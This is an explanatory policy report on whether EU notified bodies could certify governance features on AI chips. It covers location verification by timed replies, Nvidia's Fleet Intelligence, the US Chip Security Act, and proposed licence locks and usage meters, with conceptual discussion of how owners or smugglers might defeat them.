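# Could notified bodies certify AI governance features on chips?

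## How notified bodies work and what they would be asked to certify

A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that checks products against European Union law before manufacturers put them on sale. Member states appoint these bodies, and the makers of lifts, gas appliances, medical devices and many other goods hire them. AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run AI models, may one day need similar checks. Several proposals would add governance features to these chips. Such features are functions in the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware) or its enclosure that report or limit how people use the chip. A government that relies on one of these features needs to know it works. No law requires a notified body to certify them. The questions are whether notified bodies could do so and how far anyone could rely on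 the certificate.

Proposals centre on three features. Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner or exporter says it is. It would guard against diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow.

Usage metering keeps a tamper-resistant count of the computation a chip has done. A developer could use this count to show a regulator how large a training run was without handing over the model or the data.

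A licence lock stops or slows a chip unless the chip has a valid, signed permission to run. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compared this to the product keys that unlock paid software. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the permission periodically, and could withhold it from an owner who bought the chip in breach of export rules.

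### A boiler's route to the market

Two texts from 2008, which together form the New Legislative Framework, set the pattern for notified bodies. *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union is a template that gives legislators model articles and a choice of assessment procedures to copy into laws on particular products. Regulation 765/2008 covers accreditation and the general principles of the CE mark. It also covered checks on products already on the market until a separate regulation took over that part in 2019.

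The Decision is a template for product laws and does not bind manufacturers on its own. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022) counted 23 product laws and one delegated act that followed the template at that time. The EU would first have to pass a law requiring the feature on chips. Under the template, that law could assign the checks to notified bodies, the manufacturer or a public authority.

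EU product law starts with essential requirements, which set the result a product must achieve but leave the engineering open. A gas boiler, for example, must not give off dangerous amounts of carbon monoxide. This approach dates from 1985, when the European Commission proposed to stop writing detailed technical rules into product legislation. The requirements must still be precise enough for someone to assess a boiler against them when no technical standard exists.

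A harmonised standard usually exists. Three European standards organisations (CEN, Cenelec and ETSI) write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a boiler that follows it meets the requirements it covers. Manufacturers may show that they meet the requirements another way, but most prefer to follow the standard.

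Governance features have no harmonised standard, because such standards support legal requirements and no EU law yet requires the features. When a notified body tests finished products and no standard exists, Decision 768/2008 leaves the choice of tests to the body, so two bodies could choose very different ones. A standard would also be slow to arrive. Ashton notes in *European product act*, a 2026 briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the Commission's own evaluation drew attention to the slow delivery of standards. A political deal of June 2026 would let the Commission write substitute specifications under existing product laws, but it could do so without first asking the standards organisations only as a last resort.

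The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the boiler meets the law. Legislators choose the procedure from a set of standard modules, lettered A to H, and are supposed to pick more demanding ones for riskier products. Six of the modules matter most for chips.

| Module | Who checks what |
|---|---|
| A | The manufacturer assesses its own product and declares that it conforms (self-declaration). |
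| B | A notified body examines the technical design and certifies it as a type (type examination). |
| C | The manufacturer declares, on its own word, that the units it makes match the certified type. |
| D | The manufacturer makes the same declaration, and a notified body audits its quality system for production. |
| F | A notified body tests every unit, or a random sample from each lot, against the certified type. |
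| H | A notified body approves and audits a quality system that covers both design and production. |

Module E is a lighter version of module D that covers only final inspection and testing, and module G is for one-off products. Module B covers only design, so legislators have to pair it with one of the production modules. Module H can be used alone, but the notified body issues a certificate for the individual design only if the law requires the H1 variant.

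Suppose the law on boilers requires B and then D. The manufacturer applies to one notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not applied to any other. It submits specimens of the boiler along with drawings, circuit diagrams, a risk analysis and test reports, which may include reports from its own laboratory. Engineers at the notified body review the design in the documents, check that the specimens match it, and run their tests. A law can also allow type examination from documents alone, but that would be poorly suited to a chip that people will try to break.

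If the boiler fails, the body must refuse the certificate, give its reasons, and tell the other notified bodies. If it passes, the certificate identifies the approved type and lists the conclusions and any conditions. The body may release its evaluation report only if the manufacturer agrees. The Commission and the member states may request the test results and the technical file, but the Decision gives governments outside the EU no such right. That would matter for chips because CNAS's case for on-chip features begins with enforcing American export controls.

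The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the boiler. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the law, even when a notified body did much of the assessment. The body's identification number follows the mark only if the body was involved in controlling production, as it is under modules D and F. Buyers have often misunderstood the mark. The European Commission cites a 2004 Swedish study in which consumers took it for a sign of origin, or for proof that an authority had tested and approved the product.

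Market surveillance is the last stage. National authorities can examine boilers already on sale, order the manufacturer to fix a fault, and have the product withdrawn or recalled. They can also act against a boiler that meets every rule but turns out to be dangerous. They check only a small share of goods, and a reform was still in preparation in September 2026, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

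### Who appoints, vets and pays the assessors

Each member state has a notifying authority, which assesses a candidate body and then notifies the Commission and the other member states that it has designated the body for a particular law. The authority sends this notification through NANDO, the Commission's online system. *Notification*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), explains that NANDO also provides a list of all notified bodies. After a notification, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the candidate is accredited, and two months if it is not.

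Accreditation is a separate check on technical competence. National accreditation bodies perform it as a public function, and under Regulation 765/2008 they review one another through the European Cooperation for Accreditation. Notified bodies do not have to be accredited, but accreditation is the preferred way under the framework to show their competence.

Designation covers specific products and modules, so a firm that certifies boilers could not start certifying chips under its existing designation. It would need staff with enough knowledge and experience of the technology in each kind of product it certifies. For a licence lock, this means staff who know how to attack one.

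The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. Decision 768/2008 includes rules to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Assessors may not design, sell or use the products they assess, or offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence. The pay of managers and assessors may not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. But this rule doesn't cover the firm's own income, which still rises with the number of clients, and a client who finds one body too strict can take the next product to another.

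Under the older rules, manufacturers shopped around for notified bodies with low prices or less rigorous services, according to the European Commission. In a consultation for its 2007 impact assessment, 60% of participants thought that authorities did not monitor notified bodies enough. Supervision seems to have tightened since. Authorities suspended or withdrew between two and four notifications a year from 2010 to 2012, then 72 in 2013 and 160 in 2016, before the figure fell to 37 in 2020. The Commission attributes the rise to the new framework, but some of it may come from record-keeping, since the database had no category for suspensions before 2013. The figures also leave out any weak bodies that escaped sanctions.

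### Four things a certificate would have to cover

Product law mostly assumes that owners want their products to be safe. A family with a gas boiler, for example, gains nothing by disabling the flame sensor. The law therefore concentrates on the manufacturer, who might cut corners, and on the period before sale. Electricity meters and truck tachographs are among the exceptions. The owner of a chip with a licence lock, unlike the boiler's owner, may be far better off if the lock fails.

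CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a feature, including an ordinary company that wants to evade a regulation. For certification, it helps to distinguish three kinds of adversary.

- The manufacturer earns money from sales, and a feature that annoys customers or closes off markets costs it some. It also writes most of the documents that the notified body reads.
- The owner has the chip in hand, with as much time and equipment as the prize is worth.
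- The outsider is anyone else: a smuggler, a criminal who sells a bypass, a foreign intelligence service. Some outsiders might want the reverse of what the owner wants, and try to trigger a licence lock so that somebody else's data centre stops.

A certificate that people could rely on against all three would have to establish that:

1. the design is sound;
2. each chip that leaves the factory matches the design;
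3. the feature still works where the owner has installed the chip;
4. the feature goes on working after updates and new attacks.

Modules B and H1 are both suitable for certifying the design. The difficulty is judging whether a design is "sound". An engineer can measure the carbon monoxide in a boiler's exhaust and compare it with a limit, but can test a licence lock only by trying to defeat it and reporting which attacks failed and how much effort went into them. The requirement would therefore have to specify the kind of attacker, because a location check that catches a careless reseller may be useless against a state with its own chip laboratory. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings for this reason. It judged in 2024 that commercial versions of the underlying technology were not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

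The manufacturer has the best chance to cheat here. It could build in an undocumented way around the feature and omit it from the drawings it submits, and an examination on paper would probably miss this. Outsiders matter too, because they will look for honest mistakes that the examiners overlooked. To avoid relying on a single examination, CNAS proposed hiring teams to attack the features, rewarding people who report flaws, and using export licences to open one market at a time as the features were shown to work.

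Modules C, D and F all address whether manufactured products match the approved type, but their checks differ greatly in strength. Under Module C, the only assurance is the manufacturer's own declaration. Under Module D, the notified body audits the factory periodically and may also make unannounced visits. Under Module F, the notified body tests the products, and the manufacturer chooses whether it tests every unit or a random sample from each lot.

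Sampling works well for detecting faults that spread through a whole lot, but poorly for detecting a few chips that someone has altered on purpose. If one chip in a hundred has a disabled feature, a random sample of 100 from a large lot will miss all the altered chips about 37% of the time. At one in a thousand, this rises to about 90%. The procedure also assumes homogeneous lots, and the manufacturer presents the lots. A manufacturer that wanted to favour one customer would have an incentive to keep that customer's chips out of the sample.

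Secret keys create a problem for certifying chips that does not arise with boilers. A feature that reports to someone else needs attestation, which is a statement about the chip's identity or software that the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Each chip needs a different key. Two chips can have identical circuits and pass identical tests even though an outsider or a factory employee has a copy of one chip's key and can forge its reports.

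The notified body does not visit the chip owner's premises under any of the modules. Decision 768/2008 places duties on "economic operators", which means the manufacturer, its authorised representative, the importer and the distributor. A company that buys chips and runs them in its own data centre is none of these, so under the template it has no duty to keep the feature intact or to let an inspector in. A law on chips could add such duties, and the template allows a certificate to include information for "in-service control", but someone would still have to carry out that control.

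The main adversary at this point is the chip's owner, perhaps using a tool bought from an outsider. The problem is worse for diverted chips, because they may be in a country where no European authority can inspect them. As a modest first step, CNAS suggested making chips tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves a permanent trace. That could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, but it would be much less useful where they cannot.

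**Updates and new attacks.** As Ashton points out, the framework applies mainly when a product first goes on the market, but it does provide for some later changes. Under module B, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity, and the body must approve it. The body must also follow changes in the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and decide whether the approved type needs further examination. Legislators can also give certificates an expiry date.

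This is probably adequate for boilers, because new ways for them to leak are rarely discovered. Chip firmware changes often, and in the design that CNAS sketched, the chip would not run on out-of-date firmware, so owners could not avoid a security fix. Each fix could then be a modification that needs approval. Slow approval would leave chips running with a known vulnerability, but letting the manufacturer ship first and decide for itself which changes need approval would give it an easy way to weaken the feature later. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, adds reporting duties that took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

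Secret attacks are even harder to deal with. An owner or outsider who finds a way around a usage meter has good reason to keep quiet, and an unpublished method is not part of the acknowledged state of the art. Even if the flaw becomes known and the notified body withdraws the certificate, this only stops the manufacturer from selling more chips of that type. Chips already in data centres keep running unless an authority orders a recall, and the owners who have been using the flaw are the least likely to return them.

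## Location verification: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Location verification is the governance feature closest to everyday use. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool that reports where their chips are. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some kind of location check for exported chips.

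Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act both respond to chip smuggling. American export controls bar many advanced chips from China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, enforces the rules. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia. Someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Consignments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China through Southeast Asian ports in three months.

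### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite navigation would work badly for verifying a chip's location. GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and an owner could feed the receiver false ones, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading proposal instead measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* set out this delay-based method in 2024.

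The method needs landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. A single check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, to confirm which chip answered.
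4. The landmark converts the time on the clock into a maximum distance.

The random number stops the owner from preparing a reply in advance. The conversion in the last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The message has to go out and come back, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 2 milliseconds (ms). Light in a vacuum travels about 300,000 km per second, or 600 km in 2 ms, so the chip is at most 300 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit would be about 200 km. Now suppose the chip is really 1,900 km away, slightly nearer than the Chinese island of Hainan. The round trip is 3,800 km, so a reply would take at least about 13 ms, or 19 ms through fibre.

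A cautious regulator would base the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum. Most internet traffic travels through fibre, but an owner with enough money could beat a fibre-based limit by sending the reply over a microwave link, which is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 1 ms, then only 1 ms of a 2 ms reply is travel time, and the chip is within 150 km. The landmark could subtract the signing time to get a tighter limit, but this is safe only if its operator knows the chip's fastest possible signing time. If the landmark subtracts 1 ms but the chip can sign in 0.2 ms, the owner has 0.8 ms to spare and can place the chip 120 km farther away than the landmark calculates.

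A chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply shows very little. A chip in Singapore on a congested network might take 15 ms to answer, which gives a limit of 2,250 km and no longer rules out Hainan. Because congestion varies, the landmark can repeat the check and use the fastest reply. Combining results from several landmarks also narrows the location, since the chip has to be within every landmark's limit.

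The method is better at confirming that a chip is somewhere permitted than at finding a missing one. A smuggled chip may respond late or never, and in either case BIS could not tell whether it was in Shenzhen or in a warehouse with a broken router. The method is also too imprecise to distinguish some neighbouring countries. A circle of 300 km around Singapore includes the Malaysian state of Johor and several Indonesian islands. That hardly matters if the only concern is China, but it would if an export licence named a single country or data centre.

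All of this assumes that only the chip holds its key. If someone copies the key, a small computer next to the landmark could answer on time while the chip itself runs in another country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an owner with physical access may be able to extract the key. They propose recognising each GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip) by physical quirks of its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small tests.

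### What it would cost and who should run it

In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways to check a chip's location. They rated each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that the most feasible were physical inspections and "ping-based" checks, in which servers exchange messages with the chip. They found ping-based checks more robust than inventory software, inspections by post or video, and other kinds of geolocation.

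The researchers judged that a ping-based system would have a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. In a companion analysis, CSET found pinging more cost-effective than inspections and recommended a small number of inspections as a supplement. This cost advantage should grow as more chips go into use, because one server can check many chips, while every inspection requires staff time.

According to Transformer, earlier IAPS estimates suggest the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is little compared with $1 billion of chips smuggled in three months, but it covers only the equipment that raises the alarms, not the staff who would investigate them.

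Renting landmarks could cost less than this. Researchers used servers rented from Google's cloud when they demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. But the renter has to trust the cloud company about where each server is. If a server is 500 km from its stated position, any distance measured from it could be wrong by up to 500 km.

CSET's researchers expect the system to have moderate benefits by generating leads for investigators and raising smugglers' costs, but they warn that its "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention. A late or missing reply gives BIS a reason to look into a chip but does not prove that anyone smuggled it.

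Their advice on organisation is the most relevant to certification. They suggest that BIS should at first let each responsible company choose its own method, and require a particular one only after a period of testing. They also suggest that one organisation should know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and report any chip that is somewhere else. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. For the servers themselves, CSET recommends a third party that BIS has certified, to avoid conflicts of interest.

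A chip designer that ran the servers would have a conflict of interest, because it would have to report its own customers, and each report could lose it a buyer or attract an investigation. An outside operator would remove that conflict. Like a notified body, it would be a private organisation with government approval, but it would run a service for as long as the chips were in use.

### What Nvidia has announced

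Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a free tool for data centre operators to monitor the temperature, power use and faults of their GPUs. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on the computers that house the GPUs, and the agent sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. The agent cannot change any settings on the computer, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

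Fleet Intelligence also performs attestation on some chips. As Nvidia describes the process, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's state, which the GPU signs using certificates stored on the device. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's verification service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Attestation runs daily or when the operator requests it.

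A pass is good evidence that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not of where the GPU is. A GPU in Shenzhen with the correct firmware could produce the same valid signature as one in Singapore. Nvidia would have to add another check to learn anything about location, such as timing how long the GPU takes to reply.

Attestation also works only on Nvidia's newer chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor chips from the older Hopper generation but cannot attest them. Hopper includes the H100, which vendors have sold openly at a market in Shenzhen. The limit may come from Nvidia's software rather than the hardware, since the demonstration with Google's servers used H100s.

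On 30 November, Nvidia announced a new purpose for Fleet Intelligence. It will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, which it described as a secure way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and that the company would continue to visit customers' sites to check on chips it had sold.

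Nvidia did not say how the tool establishes location. A year earlier, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had built and privately demonstrated an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in. In its announcement, Nvidia did not say whether Fleet Intelligence now includes this software, how precise its results are, whether anyone outside the company has tested it, or what Nvidia would do about a chip that stopped reporting.

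One location field in Fleet Intelligence would be nearly worthless as evidence of where a machine is. When operators enrol a machine, they can give it a "compute zone", a label used to group machines on their dashboard. The label is optional and the operator can overwrite or erase it, according to Nvidia's instructions, so a smuggler could enter "Singapore" for a machine that is somewhere else. Nvidia has not said that the BIS audits will rely on this label, and it would be surprising if they did. But an auditor who sees a location in a report would need to know whether it was measured or entered by the operator.

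The requirement leaves out American cloud companies and foreign firms that buy chips for their own use. The 100,000 GPUs are also a small share of those in service, since Nvidia's cloud fleet alone has hundreds of thousands. A shell company that plans to vanish has no reason to keep the agent running. The rule will probably influence legitimate resellers more, because they want to keep Nvidia's goodwill. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has an office in Malaysia, said his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

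Even a perfect location check would not stop developers from getting around export controls through remote access. A developer in China can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, and those chips would pass every location check because they have not moved. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and for what.

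In November 2026, the Commerce Department addressed remote use with an interim final rule (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 16 November 2026). The rule requires companies to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS said that these countries posed a higher than normal risk of diversion, and that it aimed to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide. A licence application lets BIS ask who will rent the chips, which no test of the chip could show.

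### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a matching bill in the House. The original version gave companies 180 days after enactment to comply. Critics called this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. Supporters replied that no such change was needed. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS estimated that a firmware update could be ready in as little as six months.

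The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this version at length. Its deadline is one year, which is too short to design a new chip but probably long enough to update the firmware on an existing one.

The amended bill would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure and would not have to be in the chip itself. Periodic audits at the buyer's premises would qualify, and so would ping-based checks. The Commerce Department would decide which of these companies must use, so the bill could become law without ping-based checks ever being required.

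Rehman points out that "periodic" audits can be announced in advance, and a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips out, or bring borrowed ones in, before they arrive.

An assessor would also find the wording difficult to apply. The mechanism must allow reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. The clause doesn't specify a maximum distance, an error rate or a kind of attacker. Because it refers to the techniques available on one day, a company could argue that it need not adopt a better method invented a year later. An EU notified body, by contrast, has to follow changes in the state of the art after it certifies a design.

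The chip industry has opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and called for a full study of technical feasibility first. In March 2026, the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

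Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he had discussed the technical details with Nvidia. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he summed up the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

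Foster wants his bill to pass, and the association's members would have to pay for the tracking, so neither is neutral. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence. It had shown a location tool privately by December 2025, and a year later it made a tool with a location function compulsory for some customers. This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in general. They can still fairly be called "untested" in one sense, because a system that locates the chips of cooperative customers may fail against an owner who attacks it.

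Some of the opposition is about trust rather than engineering. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and the company replied that they contained no kill switches or backdoors. Location checks require neither, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, stresses that the software would not let anyone see what a chip is computing. Foreign buyers may still prefer a chip that does not report its location, so Nvidia could lose sales whether or not their fears are justified.

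Supporters now hope to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills senators were considering including. Negotiations were continuing when Rehman wrote on 18 November, and a final text was expected in December.

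Political pressure has grown since then. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

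*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asking in his opening statement whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". At present Nvidia designs the chips, writes the firmware, sets the reference values and runs the service that compares the chips against them. In EU terms this is close to self-declaration. An independent assessor could take over only the checks that concern the chip itself.

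### What belongs to the chip and what belongs to the service

Location verification depends on accurate responses from the chip and on an organisation that requests them, keeps records and acts on the results. A product assessor, such as a notified body, could test the chip in a laboratory but not the organisation.

| Part of the system | Belongs to | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
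| Key storage | Chip | How hard it is to extract or copy the key |
| Signed firmware | Chip | Whether the chip rejects firmware that the manufacturer has not signed |
| Reply time | Chip | The shortest and longest times the chip takes to sign a challenge |
| Landmark servers | Service | Whether they are where the operator says, and whether anyone has tampered with them |
| Chip registry | Service | Whether it shows the right owner and place for each chip after every resale |
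| Follow-up | Service | Whether anyone investigates chips that answer late or stop answering |

Reply time is the easiest of these to certify because an engineer can measure it, like the carbon monoxide in a boiler's exhaust. The engineer would have to find the chip's fastest reply under any conditions, including when an owner cools it and raises its clock speed. A certificate could then state that the chip never signs in less than, say, 0.8 ms, and the landmarks could safely subtract that much. A firmware update might change the figure, so the assessor would have to measure it again.

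Testing signed firmware takes more ingenuity. The assessor can try to load altered firmware, or an old version with a known flaw, and see whether the chip accepts it. Key storage is the hardest to test, because the result depends on the skill and equipment of whoever attacks the chip. All three tests need only a few specimens, the design documents and a laboratory, which Module B, the EU's type examination, already provides for.

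The Fleet Intelligence agent falls between the two groups. An assessor could examine a given version of the software, and this is easier because the source code is public. But the agent runs on the owner's computer, and the owner can switch it off. The regulator would then receive no information from it, even though the certificate would still be accurate.

A landmark, by contrast, can move after an audit, and a registry can go out of date after the next resale. Someone with authority over the operator has to check both repeatedly for as long as the system runs. Notified bodies have no such authority under the EU's template. CSET's proposal that BIS certify the operator would fill this gap, but the certificate would cover an organisation rather than a product.

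Suppose an EU notified body certified the chip and BIS certified the operator. A regulator would need both certificates to believe a report that the chip was in Singapore. It would also need to know that the report came from a timed reply rather than a label the owner had typed in. Neither certificate would establish this unless its terms covered the link between the two systems.

Follow-up matters most for catching smugglers and depends least on the chip. Instead of forging a reply, a smuggler can disconnect the chip from the landmarks and run it on a private network, where its key, firmware and signing speed all remain as the assessor certified them. A licence lock could stop a chip that had not checked in. With location verification alone, someone has to notice that the chip has stopped replying and go to look for it. BIS has very few people to send, and if the buyer was a shell company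 of the kind Grunewald describes, it may no longer exist by the time they arrive.

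## Usage meters and licence locks: what has been proposed and built

A licence lock would stop a smuggled chip when its permission ran out, even if nobody could find the chip or send it a signal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) traces the proposal to a 2024 study from RAND, an American research institute, which called it offline licensing.

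Usage metering uses much of the same technology as licence locks, because a chip can't enforce a usage allowance without counting how much work it does. The Chip Security Act covers only location, so it would require neither feature.

### How a licence lock works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licence lock that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The licence is a small file that contains the identity number of one chip, an allowance of work and a serial number. A regulator signs the file with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. The lock then works as follows:

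1. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before.
2. If no licence passes, the chip displays an error message and refuses to compute.
3. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a counter.
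4. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for a new licence.

Suppose a licence allows 10^21 operations and the chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

10^21 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

A chip running at half that speed would take 58 days to use up the same licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes RAND's version, in which the chip slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping when the licence runs out. The next 10^21 operations would then take almost eight years.

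Petrie proposes counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits, instead of operations. Every AI chip can count them, and comparing several clocks on the same chip could reveal tampering. His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at 2 billion cycles per second. Cycles measure a chip's running time well but give only an upper limit on how much work it did. That limit is enough for a licence lock but less useful for reporting on a training run.

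The permanent record in step 3 is a weak point, because one licence would work forever if the owner could restore an old copy of the chip's memory. Petrie suggests recording each licence with microscopic fuses, which the chip can burn but nobody can easily restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare. At one fuse per licence, monthly licences would need 60 fuses over five years, and daily licences more than 1,800. Longer licences would save fuses, but a smuggled chip could run for up to a month on a monthly licence.

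Restarts make the shortage of fuses worse, because in this simple design the chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers down and must burn another fuse for a new licence. Petrie proposes instead that the chip generate a random number at each start and accept only a licence that includes it. An old licence would never match, so the chip would need no record of past ones. But the regulator's server would have to respond every time a chip restarted.

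An honest regulator could still lose control of the lock in other ways. Owners could stockpile licences, though the regulator could demand attestation that a chip had used its previous one before issuing another. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two out of three.

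Petrie warns that a licence lock in firmware would be vulnerable to physical attacks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building the lock into the chip's circuits, as thousands of separate "security blocks". Each block checks its own licences, keeps its own counter and controls a small but essential job, such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

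The main version of this design stores no secret on the chip, because each block needs only the regulator's public key. This avoids the key theft that threatens location checks. However, at two licences per block per day, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need 2 billion licences a day. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers added defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

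### How a chip could report its work

The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power use. They were built for debugging, so they weren't designed to stop an owner from lowering the counts. To turn them into a usage meter, the manufacturer would have to prevent such tampering and have the chip sign the counts with its secret key. A regulator could then check each signature and add up the counts from all the chips in a training run.

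If 10,000 chips each performed 10^21 operations, the total would be 10^25. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this has "high impact capabilities", and places extra duties on its developer. Ansari notes that regulators currently rely on developers' own figures for training computation and have no independent technical way to check them.

Even an accurate meter can give a misleading total if the owner withholds some reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises this problem for signed records of AI workloads, which an owner could delete or hide. A running total would help, because if a chip's total rises from 5 × 10^20 to 9 × 10^20 between two reports, the owner has to account for 4 × 10^20 operations. But this works only for chips the regulator knows about.

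Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre could use such records to declare what its chips had done, let an outsider verify the declarations, and show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

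*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, which moves the meter out of the AI chip. Its design, FlexHEG, places the chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor, the "guarantee processor", which monitors the data and instructions that go in and out. The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records and certify that a model took fewer operations than an agreed limit, without disclosing the exact number. They could also enforce licences.

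Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the guarantee processor could check the AI chip's reports by repeating some of the chip's calculations and comparing the results. Nvidia's Blackwell chip divides its work among 192 similar units, so a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power could check one unit at a time.

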